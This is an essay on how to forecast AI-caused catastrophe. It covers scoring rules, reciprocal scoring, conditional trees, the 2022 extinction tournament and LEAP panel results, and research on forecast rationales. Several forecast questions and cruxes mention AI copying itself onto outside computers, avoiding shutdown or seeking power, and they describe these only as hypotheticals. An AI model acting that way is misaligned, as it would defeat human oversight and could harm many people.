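A tournament that paid its prizes in 2100 would have a similar fault. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecaster who reports a probability r of extinction scores r² if humanity survives and is not scored otherwise. The best report is therefore zero, even for someone who believes the risk is 20%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives an everyday example in which a manager asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and can only pay for the answer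 if it doesn't. Proper scoring rules still work if organisers check only a random tenth of the answers, but they fail here because the chance of getting paid depends on the outcome.

Few people would work hard today for money they could spend only after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. Billions of people would survive to be paid, but the exchange that owed them the money might not.

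### Interest, loans and earlier events

An exchange could make up for the interest traders lose by waiting if it invested their stakes and passed on the returns. At 4%, the dollar behind each pair of Yes and No shares would grow to about $18.20 by the end of 2100. The sceptic's 95 cents would then return $18.20 instead of the bond's $17.30, which would give her a reason to buy No. But her advantage would be only 0.07% a year, and a small fee would cancel it.

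Interest also doesn't solve the problem that nobody would be alive to collect on a Yes share if extinction happened. Even someone who believes extinction has a 20% chance should buy No, because it returns more than the bond in every future where she can spend the money. The Yes price would therefore fall towards zero however great the danger. Interest is more useful for contracts on disasters that most people would survive, because Yes holders could collect.

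Someone who expects human extinction can benefit from a bet only if she is paid beforehand. A sceptic could pay her now, and she would repay the money with high interest if humanity still exists on an agreed date. This arrangement is a loan, so the interest rate would depend on her need for cash and the sceptic's trust in her, as well as on their views of AI.

Exchanges can also offer contracts on earlier events, such as whether an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers by 2030. These pay on time, but their prices reflect only the chance of the earlier event. Suppose the price implies a 20% chance, and extinction has a 10% chance if the event happens and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk of extinction is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the 10% should have been 30%, the overall risk is 7.6%. No contract can settle which of those two figures is right, and people who disagree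 about AI risk disagree most about this figure.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer polls to markets for forecasting these risks, partly because of polls' record in the Good Judgment experiments. Polls also let organisers choose what to score, including how well people predict one another.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. It works as follows:

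1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each person researches the question and enters a forecast.
3. At the deadline, the organisers find the median forecast of each team.
4. They pay each person according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median.

If the other team's median is 3%, someone who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.0004 and someone who said 20% gets 0.0289. Everyone can be paid within days, even for a forecast about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the natural answer to choose is their best guess at it.

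Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could also agree on an answer that took no effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three answers match. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three saying zero is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if the others know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone who does it to the same answer, the only equilibrium is for all three to say 500 million. The organisers therefore need forecasters who trust one another to make an effort, and a question on which effort leads to agreement.

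AI catastrophe may not be such a question. In the mathematical version of the argument, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, and her best forecast is

(α × her own estimate + π × the average forecast she expects from others) ÷ (α + π)

Karger and colleagues assume that every forecaster starts without a prior opinion and receives an independent, unbiased piece of evidence. A forecaster then has no reason to expect others to differ from her, so her estimate of the risk matches her estimate of their forecasts, and she reports honestly. But if she believes the risk is 10%, knows that most forecasters say about 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the formula gives a weighted average of 4%.

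The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can extract common knowledge but discourages people from revealing anything more. The same objection applies to any scheme that rewards people for agreeing. Lehmann describes a game in which players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because few others will know the species.

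Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The reply is weaker for a failed safety test inside an AI company. If each person has a 1% chance of hearing about it, the chance that they all miss it is about 60%. Even if one person hears about it, that may not be enough, because the median barely moves until she convinces many of her teammates.

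### How well reciprocal scoring has worked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The third could win $100 in a random draw.

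| What earned the prize | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Luck | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The people paid for accuracy and those paid for matching were both more accurate than the group with no incentive, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two paid groups (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people paid for accuracy did slightly better.

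Lehmann notes that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Participants had to match 17 superforecasters, whom the organisers scored against reality, and could reasonably assume that the superforecasters knew more than they did. Two similar teams predicting each other would have no better-informed group to match. The questions also resolved in under four weeks. Lehmann also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. Such events are closer to catastrophic risks, but researchers can measure accuracy only if the questions resolve soon enough.

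Karger and colleagues also tried the method with two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020 the teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies or combinations of policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters as a whole expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 without new policies, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams had read many of the same epidemiological models, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the rankings were right.

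In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Forecasters would be much more tempted to adjust their forecasts on AI risk, where opinions differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Splitting a distant risk into nearer events

A conditional tree links a distant outcome to events that will resolve sooner. Forecasters give a probability for an early event, then estimate the probability of the later outcome twice, once assuming the early event happens and once assuming it doesn't. They can add further events between the early event and the outcome. As the earlier events resolve, observers learn which branch of the tree applies.

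The tree is only useful if the early events matter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the Evidence Ratio to measure this. For an outcome X and an early event A, it is

|mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The means and standard deviations are taken across forecasters, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means the event would change forecasts a lot and forecasters agree on what they would then believe.

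In one of their illustrations, forecasters predict whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and then whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. The average probability they give for such growth is 45% if AI passes the test and 10% if it doesn't, a difference of 35 percentage points. Suppose the standard deviations of these forecasts are 10 and 4 points, which average 7. Ignoring ε, the Evidence Ratio is then 35 ÷ 7, or 5. If forecasters disagreed three times as much within each branch, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. If the first question were instead whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series, the average forecast for growth would be the same in both branches and the ratio would be zero.

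The ratio doesn't account for how likely the early event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues note that it is too unlikely to make a good forecasting question. A group that shares a mistaken theory can also produce a high ratio, because its members will agree closely within each branch.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, estimated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This measure takes into account the likelihood of the event the question asks about. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned their ideas into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. On average, the questions resolving by 2030 were nine times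 as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites (p = 0.025).

Even so, the raters would learn little from any single question. On a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction, the study's best question scored 6.3% and the best popular one 0.28%. The top question asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffectual, so a yes would come late as a warning. The ratings also measure only how much people say they would change their minds. Researchers will first be able to check in 2030 whether the forecasters update as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers ten questions connected with the study that anyone can forecast.

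Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. If governments are likely to restrict AI only after it has proved dangerous, forecasters may see more risk in futures with restrictions, even if they think restrictions work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues ran into this problem with mask mandates, which are most likely when many people are dying. They told forecasters to assume each policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged.

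### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplied some of the near-term forecasts of AI progress, but it was mainly about catastrophe forecasts that nobody could score. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then joined mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

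The organisers paid for accuracy directly on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, asking participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction, which reduced the incentive to forecast a zero chance of it.

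Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 remain.

| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
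| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median forecast for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups differed most over AI. The figures for AI experts come from only about 30 people, since most of the 80 experts specialised in other subjects.

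Different expectations about how fast AI would advance explain only part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered this later survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so the higher figures may better reflect what they would say now. But the experts' median would still be six times the superforecasters'.

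### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument did not bring the groups meaningfully closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants were following Bayes' rule. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term.

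Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the question by the time they came. Another thought written comments were a poor way to settle complicated disagreements and wanted calls instead. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, while only 19% of the superforecasters did. The experts who stayed may have had unusually firm views, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

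Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to be less worried about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper, reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's views put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better.

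The pattern could also have arisen if people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an extreme forecast would then mispredict the rest of the group, even if the forecast was right. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Superforecasters also earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. A good reciprocal score therefore doesn't prove foresight about 2100.

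Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how organisers ask for them. In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, because the experts had considered the question before and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so even a much smaller effect could be larger than the whole disagreement about AI.

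### Eight weeks with the opposing side

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project for people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking by video. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

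The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. Much of the small movement had other causes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

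Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. So the participants looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

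The participants were chosen because they disagreed, which made a decisive crux unlikely. If one question about 2030 could settle the dispute, the two sides would probably have argued about it from the start. The two sides also wanted different evidence. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

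The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore makes their views of AI look more different than they are, though the date matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

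### Taking one argument apart

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to have people forecast each premise of an argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out such an argument about AI that seeks power, with a probability for each step by 2070. Hadshar lists the first four:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
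- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems seek power and do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion worth (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the first four gives about a 14% chance of reaching the fourth step. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies a 37% chance that damage on the scale of the fourth step would lead to one.

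Good Judgment Inc. later had superforecasters review the argument premise by premise, and their overall estimate was lower than his. Small disagreements about several steps can produce a much lower total. For example, cutting each of the four probabilities above by ten percentage points reduces the result from 14% to 6%. The premises also describe only one route to disaster, so the product leaves out others, such as people deliberately using AI to kill.

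### The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The 2022 tournament's forecasts ended in October of that year, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has newer forecasts from its expert panel, LEAP. In May and June 2026, it asked panellists for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, once assuming that AI advances slowly up to 2030 and once assuming that it advances rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute reports the experts' median answers.

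| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Panellists on both sides of the debate explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

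These experts' 10% is close to the 12% from 2022, but LEAP recruited different people and asked a conditional question, so the two figures don't show whether experts have become less worried. LEAP also can't use its accuracy prizes to reward a forecast for 2100. This avoids giving panellists an incentive to say zero, but leaves them with no financial reason to think harder about this question than about any other.

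Some of the panel's other forecasts will be much easier to check. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

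### A vote share that looked like a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, had also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panellists had no option for a future in which AI stalled, and the label "slow" might have raised their expectations.

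Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. Progress in AI's mental abilities has since supported his side. In the slow scenario, AI would "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", but in 2026 it solved two Millennium Prize problems. But Bouchard's point about wording still matters for the risk forecasts. The 2% for slow progress assumes that AI becomes a capable assistant, so it doesn't show how safe the panel would consider a world in which AI stopped improving.

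Bouchard also found a mistake in how the institute reported the answers. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could answer 23% because she was sure that opinion would be divided and that about 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid". Another could reach the same figure by averaging a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. Only the second panellist's answer is also her probability of rapid progress. After Bouchard and another critic, who writes as titotal, pressed the point, the institute corrected the report and its online summary by early December 2025. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

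## What written rationales reveal and whether they improve forecasts

A panellist who answered 23% to LEAP's question about rapid AI progress could have meant either of two things, and a one-sentence explanation would have shown which. A rationale, the reasons a forecaster writes down for a probability, also gives other people something to check years before the outcome, and for AI catastrophes it may be the only thing they can ever check. Researchers have studied whether well-argued forecasts also tend to be accurate, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year.

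### What a reader can check

A reader can look for five things in a rationale:

- evidence that someone else can look up
- a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before
- the causal steps that lead from the present to the forecast event
- the best reasons to expect the opposite
- what news would change the forecast, and in which direction

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes two people who forecast whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. The other noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Readers can check that date and use it to start estimating how often such launches happen, but they cannot look up how ignored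 Kim feels.

The same checks work on a rationale about AI and jobs. In late 2025, LEAP asked what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have a year or less of experience. The share was then 7%, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one forecaster who thought the risk "skews to the low end of the distribution". The forecaster argued that companies could use outside contractors and AI tools and employ mostly mid-level staff.

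The quoted sentence gives no evidence, such as a company that has already done this. It also omits the base rate, and the base rate makes the claim harder to defend. The share is 7%, so it can fall by at most seven points, but a return to the 2023 level of 15% would raise it by eight. A forecaster who expects the share to fall needs to explain why it won't return to that level.

The causal steps are the best part because a reader can test them separately. If companies hand junior work to contractors, the contractors may hire the juniors. The share would then fall without young people losing work, and the figures would exaggerate the harm. The sentence includes no counterargument, though other panellists noted that the wider economy could recover. It also omits what would change the forecast. A reader could supply a test, since half the explanation is wrong if junior hiring falls while spending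 on contractors stays flat.

The forecaster may have written more than the institute quoted. A reader can learn what to watch from even this one sentence, but not from the experts' median forecast of 7.8% for 2040.

### Habits of accurate forecasters

Psychologists call a set of similar past cases a comparison class. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes from words such as "average", "last" and "than". They also measured dialectical complexity, which is how far a text weighs competing views and is typically signaled by words like "however".

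The first test covered 27,507 rationales written by 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament. The workers' accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with their use of comparison classes and 0.20 with dialectical complexity. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28 across 1,948 observations, each covering one person's forecasts for one season. Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. The correlations are modest, since even the largest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

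The evidence for other signs of skill is less consistent. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in its sample from Good Judgment Open. The best wrote longer rationales, referred more to the past and expressed more uncertainty. A program given only their text could tell the two groups apart with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But in the Good Judgment Project, tentative words such as "maybe" had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), and training that improved accuracy made forecasters use fewer of them. Rewarding forecasters for hedging might therefore increase hedging without improving accuracy.

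Researchers can now use language models to look for more than single words in rationales. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 55,463 Good Judgment rationales for sixty patterns, such as relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying, and combined the results into a single score. The combined score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for individual forecasts and 0.51 for a forecaster's whole season, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older text-analysis methods. The correlation is higher over a season because luck averages out.

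The mark is better at finding bad forecasts than at picking out the best ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts by their marks into nine equal groups. From the lowest group to the third-lowest, the average Brier score improved by 0.09 relative to the crowd. Across the middle three groups it improved by only 0.01, and across the top three by 0.02. A policymaker could use such a mark to set aside the weakest rationales but would learn little about which of the rest to trust.

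Six of the seven authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects rationales, but they registered their main test in advance. GPT-4o saw each probability along with the text, so its marks may partly reflect the probabilities. Its training data might also have included the outcomes of the 2011–2015 events, but the correlations were nearly as high, at 0.16 and 0.46, on a separate set of forecasts collected after that data ended. A forecaster's accuracy in one season still predicted their accuracy in the next better than the mark did. The mark is most useful when forecasters have no track record, as is the case for everyone on long-term AI risk.

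### Does asking for better reasoning improve accuracy?

These correlations don't show that writing a good rationale makes a forecast better, because careful people may do both well. The Good Judgment Project came closer to testing this with an experiment in its fourth season. It judged some trained forecasters on how well their rationales followed its guidelines, which included giving comparison classes, explaining updates and allowing for surprises, and others on both reasoning and accuracy. The table gives results from Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues for people who wrote at least ten rationales. Accuracy is in standard deviations, and higher is better.

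| Trained forecasters | Basis for judging them | Accuracy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Accuracy | 0.01 | 46 |
| Working alone | Reasoning | 0.00 | 62 |
| Working alone | Both | 0.09 | 58 |
| In teams | Accuracy | 0.21 | 54 |
| In teams | Reasoning | 0.18 | 73 |
| In teams | Both | 0.22 | 68 |

Judging people on their reasoning made their rationales about a third longer and left their accuracy almost unchanged. In a regression over all four seasons, it raised accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. So organisers can't count on getting better forecasts by demanding better explanations, but anyone who wants the explanations for their own sake can ask for them with very little loss of accuracy.

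Written reasons can also improve combined forecasts. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, trained a neural network to give a yes-or-no answer for each day that a Good Judgment Open question was open. The network was right on 78.8% of days when it used only the forecasters' probabilities, and on 81.3% when it was also given the question and the forecasters' reasons. A simple weighted vote was right on 78.0%.

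The network improved on the simple vote early in the period when a question was open. In the last quarter of that period, the simple vote was right 88.2% of the time and the network 84.7%, presumably because the news had settled most questions by then. Kotamraju and Blanco also report that the network more than doubled accuracy on the hardest quarter of questions, from 29% to 64%. This overstates the network's advantage, because they ranked difficulty by how often simple votes had been wrong, and almost any different method would have looked good on those questions.

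### Can readers recognise good reasoning?

IARPA, the agency behind the Good Judgment tournament, later funded research on reasoning. Its CREATE program (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) supported four projects to help intelligence analysts weigh evidence and notice their own assumptions (GCN, 2017). One was the University of Melbourne's SWARM, an online platform where groups draft and criticise reports together. According to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*, about 100 Australian researchers used it in 2020 and took three weeks to write a report on easing COVID-19 restrictions.

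*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) tested the platform with professional analysts. Reports written on it scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning than those the analysts produced with their usual tools. If the scores follow a bell curve, a report from the platform would score higher than an ordinary one about 83% of the time. But the study did not measure whether the reports' conclusions came true.

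Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, checked whether people who choose the better-reasoned text also choose the more accurate answer. Teams wrote 279 rationales for problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles and working out where a photograph was taken. Raters saw two rationales for the same problem and picked the better one. Six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning picked the rationale with the more accurate answer 76% of the time, compared with 66% for untrained raters, on the nine problems that both groups judged.

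The experts did worst on a probability problem where the teams' answers were only 7% correct on average. On that problem, they picked the more accurate rationale 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is only one problem, but the result is worrying for AI risk forecasting. Most forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, but it did. Judges who shared that view might well have marked down the few forecasters who disagreed.

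Readers also tend to rate longer rationales more highly. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that when forecasters in the Good Judgment tournament rated one another's rationales, the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length itself was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts. In the newer set of forecasts, people's ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as GPT-4o did. LEAP gives prizes for the best rationales, so its organisers could check whether long ones win more often than they should.

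### Scoring a rationale by its effect on readers

Karger and colleagues propose to ignore opinions about a rationale and measure what it does to other people's forecasts. Take each reader's Brier score before reading, subtract the score after reading, and average the result over all readers:

persuasiveness = average of [(forecast before − outcome)² − (forecast after − outcome)²]

Suppose a rationale about an AI-caused power failure moves a reader from 10% to 30%. If the failure happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.49, and the rationale earns 0.32. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.01 to 0.09, and the rationale loses 0.08. When the true chance is q, the average gain is

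0.32q − 0.08(1 − q) = 0.4(q − 0.2)

This is positive only if the true chance is above 20%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The same midpoint rule holds for any change of forecast, so an author does best by moving readers exactly to the true probability. An author who exaggerates to get attention can lose points even when the direction is right. If the true chance is 15%, the reader in this example should have moved up from 10%, but moving to 30% loses the author 0.02 points on average.

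"Persuasiveness" is a slightly misleading name, because a rationale that convinced everyone of something false would get a negative score. A sound rationale would get zero if it changed nobody's mind, for example because readers already knew what it said.

The measure needs many resolved questions. If the true chance is 30%, the reader's move to 30% is exactly right and improves the Brier score by 0.04 on average, but on any single question the score either improves by 0.32 or worsens by 0.08. An author would need to prompt about 84 such moves on unrelated questions before the average improvement was two standard errors above zero. A forecast of extinction never gets a Brier score. For such questions, Karger and colleagues would have skilled forecasters predict which explanations other skilled forecasters find most compelling. That removes the check on accuracy for the questions where persuasive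 but mistaken arguments could do the most damage.

Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues had already studied a similar measure in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (2017). They showed comments written by forecasters in one system as anonymous tips to forecasters in another. For each tip, they recorded its rating on a five-point scale, how often readers changed their forecasts, and whether the changes made the forecasts more or less accurate. Of the 8,498 tips, 4,317 led to at least one changed forecast.

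Highly rated tips changed more minds (a correlation of 0.45). But ratings had no detectable correlation with whether those changes improved accuracy (0.01), and tips that changed many minds were barely more likely to improve accuracy (0.06). The last two correlations are weak partly because many tips changed only one forecast, and whether a single change improves accuracy is largely luck.

A model based on the tips' wording predicted which ones helped, with a correlation of 0.21 on 500 tips that had each changed more than three forecasts, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Length predicted almost nothing (0.02). Helpful tips used more words such as "though" and "whereas", which connect competing considerations, and this fits the finding on dialectical complexity. Readers gave too much weight to quotations, numbers and news articles, and anyone who judges a report on AI risk by its number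 of citations may be making the same mistake.

### What forecasters publish in practice

Most public forecasts come with little explanation. Zong and colleagues began with 426,909 forecasts on Good Judgment Open and kept only 13% of them. Each one they kept had an explanation in English that was more than ten words or punctuation marks long and wasn't mostly quotation, and came from someone who had written at least five such explanations.

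| Source | How often forecasters explain | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, question on $1 billion in AI losses | Optional comments | Mostly about the question's rules |
| Metaculus, ten highest-ranked forecasters in 2021 | Comments on a median of 9% of questions | Not measured |
| Good Judgment Open | 13% of forecasts, after filtering | Median of 23 words and punctuation marks |
| Good Judgment Project | Encouraged but optional | Average of 60 words, median of 35 |
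| LEAP experts | Every question | Average of 92 words |

The Good Judgment Project's figures leave out rationales shorter than ten words, so the true average lengths were lower. In LEAP, 47% of superforecasters' rationales exceed 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'.

The table compares length, which is a poor measure of quality. None of the studies described here scores comments from a market, Metaculus and an expert panel on the same scale, and none covers the reports that Good Judgment Inc. sends to its clients. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues put the price of scoring a rationale with a newer model at under two cents, so scoring the roughly 5,000 that LEAP's experts wrote in the first three surveys would cost about $90. The harder problem is that the scoring scheme was derived from geopolitical forecasts, and nobody yet knows whether the same habits predict accuracy on AI.

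LEAP has by far the largest collection of written rationales for forecasts about AI. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of them from the first three surveys. Experts wrote over 460,000 of those words, and superforecasters and the public wrote the rest. Murphy and colleagues used the rationales to describe why some people expect fast progress and others slow progress. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 113 hours, so nearly everyone will rely on the organisers' summary and choice of quotations.

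Forecasters have little time to explain themselves. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes a question, including the writing. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar shortage of time in tournaments. Organisers need 30 or more questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and this keeps the explanations thin because 30 questions at ten hours each would take 300 hours.

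### Right for the wrong reasons

A forecaster can reach an accurate number from a mistaken theory. LEAP's experts expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. Some panellists attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If the figure does reach $20 million, both groups could score well even though they disagree about what would happen next.

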